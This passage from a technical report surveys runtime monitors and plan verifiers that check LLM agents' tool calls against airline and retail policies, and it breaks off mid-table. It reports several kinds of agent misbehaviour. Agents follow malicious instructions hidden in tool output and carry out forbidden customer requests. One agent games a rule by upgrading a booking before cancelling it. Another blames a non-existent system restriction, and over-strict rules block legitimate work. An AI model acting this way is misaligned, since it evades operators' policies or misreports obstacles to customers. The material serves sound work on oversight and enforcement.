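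Duties that apply after a violation also need their own tests. If a plan obeys N1, a model checker that begins at the plan's normal starting point never reaches a wrongful cancellation, so it never tests the duty to reinstate. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that should reach a checkpoint and, if it slips off course, should return to the start. The researchers forced the violation by moving the agent off course, then verified that the duty to return held from there. An airline could likewise start the model checker just after a wrongful cancellation and test whether every run reinstates the booking.

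## Checking during generation, before execution or at each action

A designer can check an agent's actions at three points. CaMeLoT checks them before execution, after the model has drafted a plan but before any tool has run. Winston and colleagues' framework checks at each action, after the model has written a tool call and just before the tool runs. The third option is to check during generation, while the model is still writing the call.

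### What a checker can know and prevent

A plan check has to allow for a booking of any age and cabin, but a check just before a cancellation can use the booking's record. A check during generation can also use the record, because the agent writes the cancellation call immediately before making it.

Only a check before execution can keep the agent from starting a task that it can't lawfully finish. Later checks can stop the next call but can't undo earlier ones. Checking during generation therefore prevents only what a check on the finished call would also catch. It is more efficient, though, because the software can discard a bad call and have the model continue from an earlier word, so the model doesn't have to read a rejection message.

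Checking a finished tool call usually takes the least time and effort. The check takes milliseconds when ordinary code performs it, and it requires control only of the software between the model and the tools. Checking a plan also works with any model, but the model has to write a plan that a program can analyze, and it has to rewrite that plan after each failed check. In a conversation, the model often has to write a new plan when the customer replies.

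A check during generation needs much closer access to the model, because steering the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide these probabilities, so the method works fully only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

### What blocking can enforce

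A monitor that can only block calls can't make the agent do anything. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a violation can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor that checks each step during execution has no information about future steps, and the program might stop at any moment. The monitor can therefore allow a step only if the run up to and including that step is acceptable on its own. Any rejection must come after a finite number of steps. Any policy that a monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

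A monitor can never detect a violation of the duty to confirm a cancellation, because the confirmation email might still come. It must either forbid the cancellation or accept that some confirmations never go out. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any looser policy it implies, and the strictest policy allows no actions at all. Forbidding every cancellation would therefore enforce the duty.

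Adding a deadline turns the duty into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it by blocking actions. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. One example requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After three units without a delivery, the run still complies, but the next clock tick violates the policy, and a monitor can't block a tick. For the same reason, a monitor could not enforce "confirm within 30 minutes" for the airline by blocking actions. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login.

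N3 has a similar weakness. Its "before finishing" version works only while the monitor controls when the run ends. If the customer closes the chat or the server crashes, the run ends without the monitor's approval.

The airline could get around Schneider's limit in several ways. It could block cancellations for customers with no email address on file, which removes one reason for a missing confirmation. It could replace two tools with one that cancels and then confirms. It could also check the plan in advance. The limit doesn't apply to a program that analyzes the plan, because the plan shows what the agent intends to do later.

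A monitor could also act on the program's behalf. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes monitors that halt a program, monitors that skip single actions, and monitors that insert actions. Insertion makes some duties enforceable, but not all. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that a monitor with finite memory can enforce only some of the properties that a finite automaton can recognize, even if it can both skip and insert actions.

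### Rules at each action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for runtime monitors, including ones that insert actions. A rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. The event can be an attempted action, a change in the agent's surroundings or an attempt to finish. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, have the language model reconsider, or run a predefined action. In simplified form, a rule for N3 could be:

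```
rule @confirm_before_finish
trigger  agent_finish
check    cancelled_without_confirmation
enforce  invoke_action(send_confirmation)
end
```

Someone writes the condition separately as a Python function. If the agent tries to finish with an unconfirmed cancellation, the software sends the email itself. This is reasonable for an action that does little harm and needs no judgment. But the email can still fail, and if the customer has opted out of messages, sending it would break N4. An inserted action therefore needs the same checks as the agent's own calls.

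Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on household robot tasks. The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took about a millisecond, while the average task took almost ten seconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model were cruder. One banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant.

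*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves the monitor's code correct before using it. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, together with conditions on its inputs and outputs. After a round of clarifying questions and automatic tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions for every permitted input. For N2, it might prove that the function refuses every economy booking older than 24 hours. At runtime, the software only has to call the function, but a language model supplies the arguments, so they can still be wrong.

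They also compared ways of responding to a violation. Their agents, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, faced four kinds of attack, such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The averages were:

| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
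| Explain, and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

When the agent received only an explanation, some attacks succeeded because it could repeat the unsafe action. Blocking the action without an explanation left many tasks unfinished. Combining the two stopped the most attacks and left the fewest tasks unfinished.

The experiments provide little evidence about the value of the proof itself. Successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the researchers added formal verification. A language model that judged each action directly, without generating code, also stopped every attack, although agents completed fewer tasks with it.

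### Agent-C: checking while the model writes

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use an SMT solver during generation. Their system, Agent-C, has a rule language with five main predicates. `Forall` and `Exists` constrain the calls to one tool, while `Before`, `After` and `Seq` relate the calls to two tools. A `Before` rule applies only if the agent calls the first tool, whereas a `Seq` rule requires both calls to happen in every run. Two rules for the airline could be:

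```
Before(cancel(id = b1), True,
       lookup(id = b2), b1 == b2 && state(flown(b1)) == false)

After(cancel(id = b1), True,
      confirm(id = b2), b1 == b2)
```

The first rule combines N1 with the ordering rule from earlier. The agent may cancel a booking only if it has already looked up that booking and nobody has flown on it. `True` means the rule covers every cancellation. The `state` term reads the database through a function that the tool's developer provides, so checking whether anyone has flown doesn't depend on a language model's reading of the conversation.

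The second rule is N3. A rule can refer to the results of earlier calls but not later ones, so the `After` rule can require a call to the confirmation tool but can't require that the email goes out.

Agent-C translates the rules into logic over numbered steps. The second one becomes

∀t (step t cancels b → ∃t′ > t such that step t′ confirms b)

Given the rules, the steps so far and the proposed call, the solver Z3 checks whether the run can still finish and satisfy every rule. This resembles the earlier "can comply" check, except that the unknowns are future steps instead of missing facts.

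A cancellation passes the `After` rule because a confirmation could still follow. If another rule banned confirmations, no continuation would satisfy both rules, and Agent-C would reject the cancellation. A monitor that tested only the steps so far would allow the cancellation, and the agent could then no longer comply with both rules. But Agent-C has no model of what the tools do, so the solver can still treat a confirmation as possible when the customer has no email address.

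With an open-weight model, a tool call takes shape in these steps:

1. The model writes the tool's name.
2. It writes the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model tries again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the database facts that the rules need and runs Z3.
4. If Z3 returns "satisfiable", the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and the model writes another.

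The Agent-C paper describes checking partial calls against the policy, but its published algorithm only type-checks them and runs the solver once all the arguments are present. Agent-C rejects a call unless the solver returns "satisfiable", so a solver timeout can't let a forbidden call through.

Agent-C can't rewind a closed model such as GPT-5, so it waits for a complete call, checks it and, if it rejects the call, resends the whole prompt to get a new one. This is a check at each action with automatic retries. In both versions, if the attempts run out, Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons to the conversation for the model to use on its next turn.

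Kamath and colleagues compared backtracking with resampling in Agent-C, using the open model Qwen3-8B. On airline tasks, Agent-C discarded an average of 23 output tokens per invocation with backtracking and 498 with resampling. The safe success rate was 39.3% with backtracking and 36.7% without it. On retail tasks, the rates were 42.1% and 36.5%.

With the larger Qwen3-32B, solver checks raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480, while AgentSpec raised it to 409.

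For closed models, the headline result is that Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Those starting figures combine 165 ordinary tasks from the original τ-bench with 34 hostile ones that the researchers wrote, in which the customer wants something forbidden. The separate results are more informative:

| Tasks | Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Safe success without | Safe success with |
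|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (115) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail (115) | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline (50) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Hostile retail (17) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Hostile retail (17) | GPT-5 | 70.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
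| Hostile airline (17) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Hostile airline (17) | GPT-5 | 78.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row, but safe success rose only slightly. On the ordinary airline tasks, Claude broke a rule in 30% of runs without Agent-C. Preventing those violations added only 1.5 percentage points of safe success, apparently because most of those runs then followed the rules but still failed the task.

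The benefit is clearer with hostile customers. Without Agent-C, Claude carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the hostile retail tasks. In one case, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any forbidden requests.

Weaker models gained more from Agent-C. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-32B's conformance rose from 37.7% to 100%, and its safe success from 25.5% to 53.3%. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec gave the same model slightly higher safe success than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%) but only 79.3% conformance. Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into AgentSpec's language themselves, and AgentSpec's conditions can be arbitrary Python functions, so better-written rules might have improved its results.

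The limit on blocking still applies to Agent-C. When the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call, Z3 checks whether the run may end there. If a cancellation still lacks its confirmation email, Agent-C ends the run with an error status, but the email remains unsent. The paper's theorem on whole runs covers only runs that end without this error.

### Soteria: a verified plan and a monitor

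Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, checks the plan before execution and then checks each tool call. The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are steps from one stage to the next. Most steps are tool calls. An edge can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent takes that step, such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old".

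For each stage of the plan, the verifier builds a formula that is true of every run that reaches that stage. For example, after the agent looks up a booking and computes its age, the formula includes the guarantees in those two tools' contracts. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove three properties of the plan.

The first proof shows that every tool call meets the tool's precondition. The second shows that the plan can't get stuck. For example, if one guard covered bookings up to 24 hours old and the other covered bookings over 25 hours old, a booking exactly 25 hours old would match neither guard, so the second proof would fail.

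The third proof shows that the plan follows the policy. The verifier adds a step counter, a log of calls to each relevant tool, and a record of which tool results each value came from, all of which exist only in the proof. N1 becomes the condition that, wherever the plan ends, every entry in the cancellation log has an earlier entry in the flown-check log for the same booking, with the result that nobody has flown. N3 would require a later entry in the confirmation log. The record of sources supports other rules, such as one that a refund must derive from the reservation.

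Soteria rejects any plan with a cycle, so every run that follows an accepted plan must end. A duty to do something "eventually" therefore becomes a duty to do it before the run ends. This avoids CaMeLoT's problem with endless loops, but it also means a plan can't keep retrying a failed email until it succeeds.

Reusable sub-plans keep the proofs small. These are verified procedures for common jobs such as cancelling or refunding, stored in a library, each with a contract. The planner calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the proof of the larger plan relies only on the sub-plan's contract. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini's median plan shrank from 11 stages to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the eight-retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

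The language model then carries out the plan while a monitor checks each call. The arguments and earlier results are known by then, so the monitor can test the rules directly against the trace without a solver. It tests duties such as N3 when the task ends. The monitor alone could only report a missing confirmation. The plan helps prevent one because, in a verified plan, every path that cancels a booking also confirms the cancellation.

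The plan also helps the agent recover from a block. The agent sees the plan as a flowchart, which updates as results arrive to show only the remaining steps. After a block, it can look for the next permitted step instead of improvising. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 running without checks gathered everything it needed for an exchange but then transferred the customer to a person. With Soteria, it completed the exchange.

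The plan is normally guidance, but a stricter mode permits only the steps in a fully verified plan. This preserves the verification guarantee but makes the agent rigid. If a customer who is cancelling one booking also asks about another, strict mode blocks even a harmless lookup of the second booking.

### Soteria's results

He et al. tested Soteria on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as editing files and documents. They compared it with an agent without checks, a language-model judge, AgentSpec and another runtime monitor. "Best alternative" below means the highest safe success rate among those four.

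| Tasks | Model | Completed, no checks | Safe success, no checks | Safe success, best alternative | Safe success, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline (50) | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline (50) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline (50) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
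| Retail (114) | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Retail (114) | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Retail (114) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Retail (114) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43) | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon (43) | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon (43) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
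| Toolathlon (43) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria's conformance was 100% throughout, so its completion rate equals its safe success rate. No alternative exceeded 93% on any set of tasks.

On Toolathlon, two models completed fewer tasks when they had to follow the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 16.3% of tasks without checks and 9.3% with Soteria, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 30.2% to 18.6%. Safe success still rose, because the models had broken a rule in many of the tasks they completed without checks.

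The largest gains may partly reflect a weak starting point. Without checks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5% of retail tasks, while the much older GPT-4.1 completed 74% in tests by Barres and colleagues. The models in this study ran on low reasoning effort, and each also played the customer in its own tests, which may have lowered the scores.

An experiment on the airline tasks added Soteria's parts one at a time. Each cell gives conformance, then safe success:

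| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, no checks | 64% / 34% | 58% / 28% |
| Unverified plan | 74% / 44% | 54% / 32% |
| Verified plan | 80% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 80% / 50% | 58% / 38% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 100% / 60% | 100% / 62% |

Verifying the plan raised conformance by only six points for GPT-5.4-mini and two for Gemini, while the monitor raised it by 20 and 42 points respectively. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once it had sub-plans, yet without the monitor one task in five still included a violation. The agent must often have strayed from a verified plan, and verification does little when that happens.

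The experiment has no monitor-only version, so it doesn't show how much the plan adds to the monitor. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, which He and colleagues ran five times on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. For these runs, they cut Soteria's planning retries from eight to three to save money. Average safe success was 50.8% for Soteria and 48.0% for AgentSpec, with overlapping confidence intervals. Conformance differed more clearly, at 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

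Planning also made conversations more expensive, because Soteria wrote a new plan each time the customer replied. Airline and retail tasks cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as they did without checks. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. The planner's median time per turn ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, but its slowest turns took five to eight seconds. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan each, and on those tasks Soteria cost less than the unchecked agent for all four models.

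Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas in total. The researchers corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, so the 100% scores measure agreement with rules that changed after testing began.

The final rules also fail to block the workaround described earlier for booking A, in which an agent upgrades a booking to business class and then cancels it. GPT-5.4-mini did this in one airline run without checks. The benchmark gave the run full credit, but He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit the workaround. Their cancellation formula accepts any earlier lookup that showed business class, so an agent that upgraded an unflown booking, looked it up again and ran the required flown check would satisfy the formula.

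### Choosing when to check

An airline should start with a check before each finished call. It works with any model, costs little and accounts for most of Soteria's gain in conformance. The other checks are worth adding when a norm or a task calls for them:

| Situation | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The norm concerns one call and facts on record, as N1 and N2 do | At each action, with ordinary code | The facts are available and the check takes milliseconds |
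| One action must come before another | At each action; also before execution if many costly steps come first | A late block is safe but wastes the earlier work |
| The norm requires a later action, as N3 does | Before execution, and again when the agent tries to finish | Blocking can't send the confirmation |
| The later action is harmless and needs no judgment | When the agent tries to finish, with a monitor that can act | The software can send the email itself |
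| The later action has a deadline | Before execution, with a timer that triggers the action | A monitor can't stop the clock |
| The customer keeps changing the request | Mainly at each action | Each new plan costs time and money |
| An open-weight model often proposes forbidden calls | During generation, with backtracking | Rejected calls use far fewer tokens |
| The procedure is fixed and mistakes are costly | Before execution, then allow only the steps in the verified plan | The agent can't stray from what the verifier proved |

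## When the formal norm or the facts are wrong

A solver can make no logical errors and still approve the cancellation of booking A if N2 is formalized incorrectly or if a misread date makes the booking appear 10 hours old instead of 30.

### Five errors and their symptoms

| Error | Airline example | What the airline sees |
|---|---|---|
| A missing clause | Nobody formalizes N1 | Agents cancel flown bookings, and the log shows no rejections |
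| A rule that is too loose | N2 permits early cancellation but doesn't forbid late cancellation | The rule is part of every check but never blocks a call |
| A rule that is too strict | N2 omits business class | Agents keep refusing legitimate requests and transfer more customers to staff |
| A wrong fact | The language model misreads the booking date | The verdict changes when the agent retries, or the solver's input disagrees with the database |
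| A tool that behaves differently from its model | The mail tool returns "sent" for a queued email | The trace passes every check, but the customer has no email |

Errors that block legitimate requests soon come to light because customers complain, but errors that let forbidden calls through look like normal operation. Through an audit, Yu and colleagues found such a gap in the handwritten reference rules they used to score their system, NOMOS. The retail rules omitted two clauses, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Rescoring the same agent actions with both clauses included raised the measured violation rate under NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9% of the calls that change data.

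The audit also shows how a language model can misread facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the conversations behind about 160 calls and judged whether each call broke the policy. It disagreed with the reference rules 77 times, and the records proved it wrong in 30 of those cases. In four of those 30, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour rule. A model that extracts facts for a solver could make the same mistake.

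A failed tool call can confuse an agent even when the rule works as intended. In one NOMOS run, a customer agreed to a booking, but the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, NOMOS blocked it because the customer's consent covered only one attempt, even a failed one. Yu and colleagues require new consent for each attempt because an agent could change the details in between. The agent only needed to ask the customer again, but it blamed a system restriction and transferred the customer to a person.

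Missing facts about the world can make a possible task look impossible. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery problem in which a language model omits the link between two locations. The description is well formed, but the truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan. Before training for the task, a small Llama model wrote well-formed descriptions of 76% of the paper's problems, and the planner could solve only about 10% of those.

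### Four ways to translate the airline policy

Winston and colleagues tried four designs for turning the 1,242-word airline policy into solver input:

| Design | Result | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the constraints directly | Unusable code | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| The model also receives Z3's error messages and repairs its code | 50–60 lines of valid code | Many essential constraints were missing |
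| Amazon's automated reasoning tool translates the policy | About 600 lines, covering about 95% of the policy according to a language model | Many rules were too loose |
| The same tool, with custom prompts and manual corrections | The version used in their experiment | People had to find and fix the remaining faults |

The repair loop in the second design could fix only errors that Z3 reports, such as an undefined symbol. Z3 cannot detect a baggage rule in the policy that nobody translated. The 95% figure has a similar weakness, because a clause can count as covered even when its formula forbids nothing.

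In the last design, the manual work included defining missing variables, converting timestamps and simplifying declarations. Winston and colleagues also ran the benchmark to find rules that were too loose, then repaired them. They apparently used the same airline tasks for the final test, so the runtime results reported earlier may be better than results on new tasks would be. They published no error counts for the four designs.

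Older translation results were much worse. In the test of planning descriptions that Dantas and colleagues cite, the best specially trained model captured the right meaning only 34% of the time. Newer systems do far better on clean text. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two sets of temporal-logic translations, after a review for ambiguities and inconsistencies removed 48% of the benchmark data. An airline can't remove the ambiguous parts of its policy in the same way. In *NeuroSTAR*'s work on driving laws, the main obstacle was that the formal vocabulary lacked terms for things the laws mention.

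### A cancellation rule that forbids nothing

The central error in the third design was the one-way cancellation rule described earlier, which allows some cancellations but forbids none.

The script below tests booking A against a one-way version of N2. It uses the earlier declarations and adds a variable called `allowed`.

```
(declare-const allowed Bool)
(assert (= age 30))
(assert (= cabin economy))
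(assert (=> (or (<= age 24) (= cabin business)) allowed))

(push 1)
(assert allowed)         ; could it be allowed?
(check-sat)              ; sat: the call runs
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (not allowed))   ; could it be forbidden?
(check-sat)              ; sat: no proof, so block
(pop 1)

; close the rule, then repeat the original question
(assert (=> allowed (or (<= age 24) (= cabin business))))
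(assert allowed)
(check-sat)              ; unsat: block
```

The satisfiability check lets the cancellation through. Asking the entailment question blocks it, and so does closing the rule by adding the reverse implication.

Each repair has a weakness when used alone. With the closed rule and a satisfiability check, a 30-hour-old booking with no recorded cabin still passes, as in the earlier example. With the one-way rule and the entailment question, the danger is a flown business-class booking. The one-way rule makes its cancellation allowed. If N1 takes the form "flown implies not allowed", the two formulas contradict each other, so the entailment check approves the cancellation. A single definition avoids the contradiction:

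allowed ↔ ¬flown ∧ (age ≤ 24 ∨ cabin = business)

The safest choice is to use this definition and ask the entailment question.

When NOMOS translates the airline's policy, it turns the list of grounds on which a customer can cancel into a rule that blocks cancellation when none of them holds. This rule is the inverse of the original sentence, not the contrapositive as Yu and colleagues call it, so it doesn't follow logically from the original. The translation is still right, because the airline clearly meant the list to be complete.

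### How NOMOS compiles and checks rules

NOMOS turns a written policy into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. Ordinary code first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and chooses the tools the rule should guard. People write the list in advance, along with tables showing which arguments each condition reads and which tools can change it. The model does the matching five times, and ordinary code checks every candidate rule and keeps those that appear in most of the attempts.

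The checks need only the candidate rule, the tools' published arguments and the tables. They found these defects among 79 candidates for the airline policy and 53 for retail:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule guards every tool, with no way to narrow it | A compensation rule that also guards lookups | 11 | 2 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | The insurance condition for cancelling, attached to flight changes | 8 | 1 |
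| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | Required authentication, with no tool for authenticating | 5 | 0 |
| A confirmation rule guards read-only tools | Asking for approval before checking a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Authentication required before the lookup that authenticates | 0 | 4 |

37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates had a defect. The code repaired some, rejected others, and then merged duplicates, which left ten airline rules and five retail rules. In a separate trial without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never work properly. A stronger language model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule that would have refused every airline call.

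Fixing a loose rule can make it too strict. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one rule forbade sending things to recipients the user hadn't named. It checked only an argument called `recipient`, so it never blocked the several tools that lack one. All 15 successful attacks, out of 105 attempts, used those tools. A broader rule stopped every attack, but success on tasks without an attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The broader rule also blocks legitimate tasks involving a channel or link that the agent finds while reading messages, and many Slack tasks are of this kind.

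### Replaying past conversations

A rule can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. One telecoms policy instructed the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS translated this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In the runs where the agent passed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, but it would have blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool in those runs. The mistake was therefore applying the condition to payment requests, and deleting it everywhere would have removed a useful protection.

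NOMOS flags a rule for a tool if the rule would have refused at least 90% of that tool's calls in passing runs. A threshold of 100% would have missed the payment rule because that rule allowed two requests.

A less extreme fault in the airline rules went undetected. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers change cabin if they keep the same flights. One tool handles both kinds of change, and the NOMOS rule blocked both. In the replay, the rule refused 15 calls, all cabin changes, at least four of which were legitimate. But counting refusals for any reason, NOMOS would have refused only 72% of that tool's calls, which is below the threshold.

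Comparing NOMOS with the handwritten reference rules didn't reveal the fault either. Their author had made the same mistake about cabin changes, so the reference rules also refused all 228 airline calls that NOMOS refused.

### Translating each statement three times

Amazon's service has several language models translate the same text independently. An, Bayless and colleagues explain and test this redundant translation in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Three models each translate a statement into premises and a conclusion. For example, "since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has a premise about money and a conclusion about entry.

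A solver then compares the meanings of the translations, so "age at most 24" matches "age not over 24". A translation's confidence score is the share of the three translations that imply it. By default, the service approves a statement only if all three agree and the policy entails the conclusion.

An and colleagues tested this on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, running each answer three times. Of the resulting 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were on answers that deserved approval and 558 were on answers that did not.

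| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| Two of three translations agree | 14 | 191 | 6.8% |
| All three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |

The paper's headline figure is over 99% "soundness", meaning that wrong approvals made up less than 1% of all decisions. A system that approved nothing would score 100%. An airline deciding whether to trust an approval needs the figures in the last column. Even when all three translations agreed, about one approval in 18 was wrong. Requiring agreement also eliminated nearly half of the correct approvals. Amazon accepts this because a person can handle an unapproved answer, whereas a wrong approval could mislead a customer.

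Some of the remaining errors may come from the rules, which the service had generated automatically and nobody had reviewed. All three translations relied on these rules, so if N2 omitted business class, three correct translations of a customer's request would lead to the same wrong verdict.

People can fix such rules. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, 11 of 44 correct answers passed under the unreviewed rules, as did two wrong ones. After several hours of human review, 20 correct answers and no wrong ones passed. Only about a third of the 62 test cases were new to the reviewers, so the gain may be smaller on questions they haven't seen.

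Exceptions elsewhere in the document repeatedly caused problems. One Ryanair rule denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section grants refunds to passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation made both rules absolute, so they contradicted each other, and the service exposed the contradiction when someone asked about denied boarding.

### A test procedure

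A team can start by matching every clause of the policy to a formula, and every formula to a clause. This catches omissions. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that language models sometimes fail to formalize part of a statement, and proposes an automated check that a formula covers each clause. For each permission, the team should also work out what the formula implies when the condition is false, which would expose the one-way rule.

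Clause-by-clause review can miss exceptions in other sections, and people are poor at predicting what a set of formal rules allows. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which people reviewed changes to computer access policies. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when they had a readable summary of the requests each policy allowed. An airline could similarly have a solver generate sample bookings, then ask its staff whether the verdict on each one is right.

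Translating a formula into English and back is another way to review it. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a language model translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the English versions of rules that failed the test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as those that passed. But the two formulas can be equivalent and both wrong. The one-way version of N2 could easily pass, because its English translation, "customers may cancel within 24 hours or in business class", is how many airlines would write the rule.

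Consistency checks come next, both on the rules alone and with the facts of sample cases. They find contradictions like the one in the Ryanair policy, but they can't find a rule that is consistent and wrong, such as the one-way version of N2.

The team then needs traces with known verdicts, including cases on both sides of every limit:

| Trace | Right verdict | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
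| Cancel an unflown economy booking at exactly 24 hours, then confirm | Allow | "Less than 24" instead of "at most 24" |
| Cancel the same booking at 25 hours | Block | A one-way rule |
| Cancel an unflown business booking at 30 hours, then confirm | Allow | A missing ground for cancellation |
| Cancel a flown business booking | Block | A missing N1 |
| Cancel two eligible bookings, confirm one and finish | Block the finish | An N3 that doesn't distinguish bookings |
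| Cancel a 30-hour-old booking with no recorded cabin | Look up the cabin first | A check that assumes favorable facts |

The tests should start from raw conversations and database records, so they also cover the extraction of facts. The team should also compare what each tool returns with what happened, for example by checking that a test email arrives.

A handful of traces is not enough, because a wrong formula often gives the right verdict. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) examined 950 formal translations written by language models. Of these, 260 got the same solver verdict as a trusted reference formula but were not equivalent to it. If the team has a second, independently written formula, a solver can search all possible bookings for one on which the two disagree. For "less than 24" and "at most 24", it would return an economy booking exactly 24 hours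 old. This still misses mistakes that both formulas share, as with the rule on cabin changes.

The last test before launch is to replay past runs. This helps find rules that are too strict, because real customers make requests that no test writer imagined. The team should read a sample of the refusals even when no rule crosses the threshold, since four wrongly refused cabin changes are enough to reveal a bad rule. To find rules that are too loose, the team also needs recorded runs with known violations and a list of rules that never block anything.

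Replay can't test a rule on calls that rarely occur in the records. For example, the airline confirmation rule guards six tools, but the replay couldn't test it on the one that issues compensation certificates because no passing run included a call to it. Replay also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, because the recorded agent carries on as if the call had gone through. The team has to run the agent with the gate switched on to see its response.

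## How much compliance improves

Studies of plan checking report at least five different measures, and a system can score well on one and badly on another.

### Five measures on ten customers

Suppose the airline tests an agent on ten customers who each want to cancel an unflown booking. Under N2, customers 1 to 6 may cancel. Customers 7 to 10 have old economy bookings and will take a later flight if the airline won't cancel. A checker enforces N1 and N2 before each cancellation, but nobody has added N3 yet. Afterwards, a person audits every trace against all three norms.

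| Customers | What happens | Norm broken? | Right outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The agent cancels and sends a confirmation | No | Yes |
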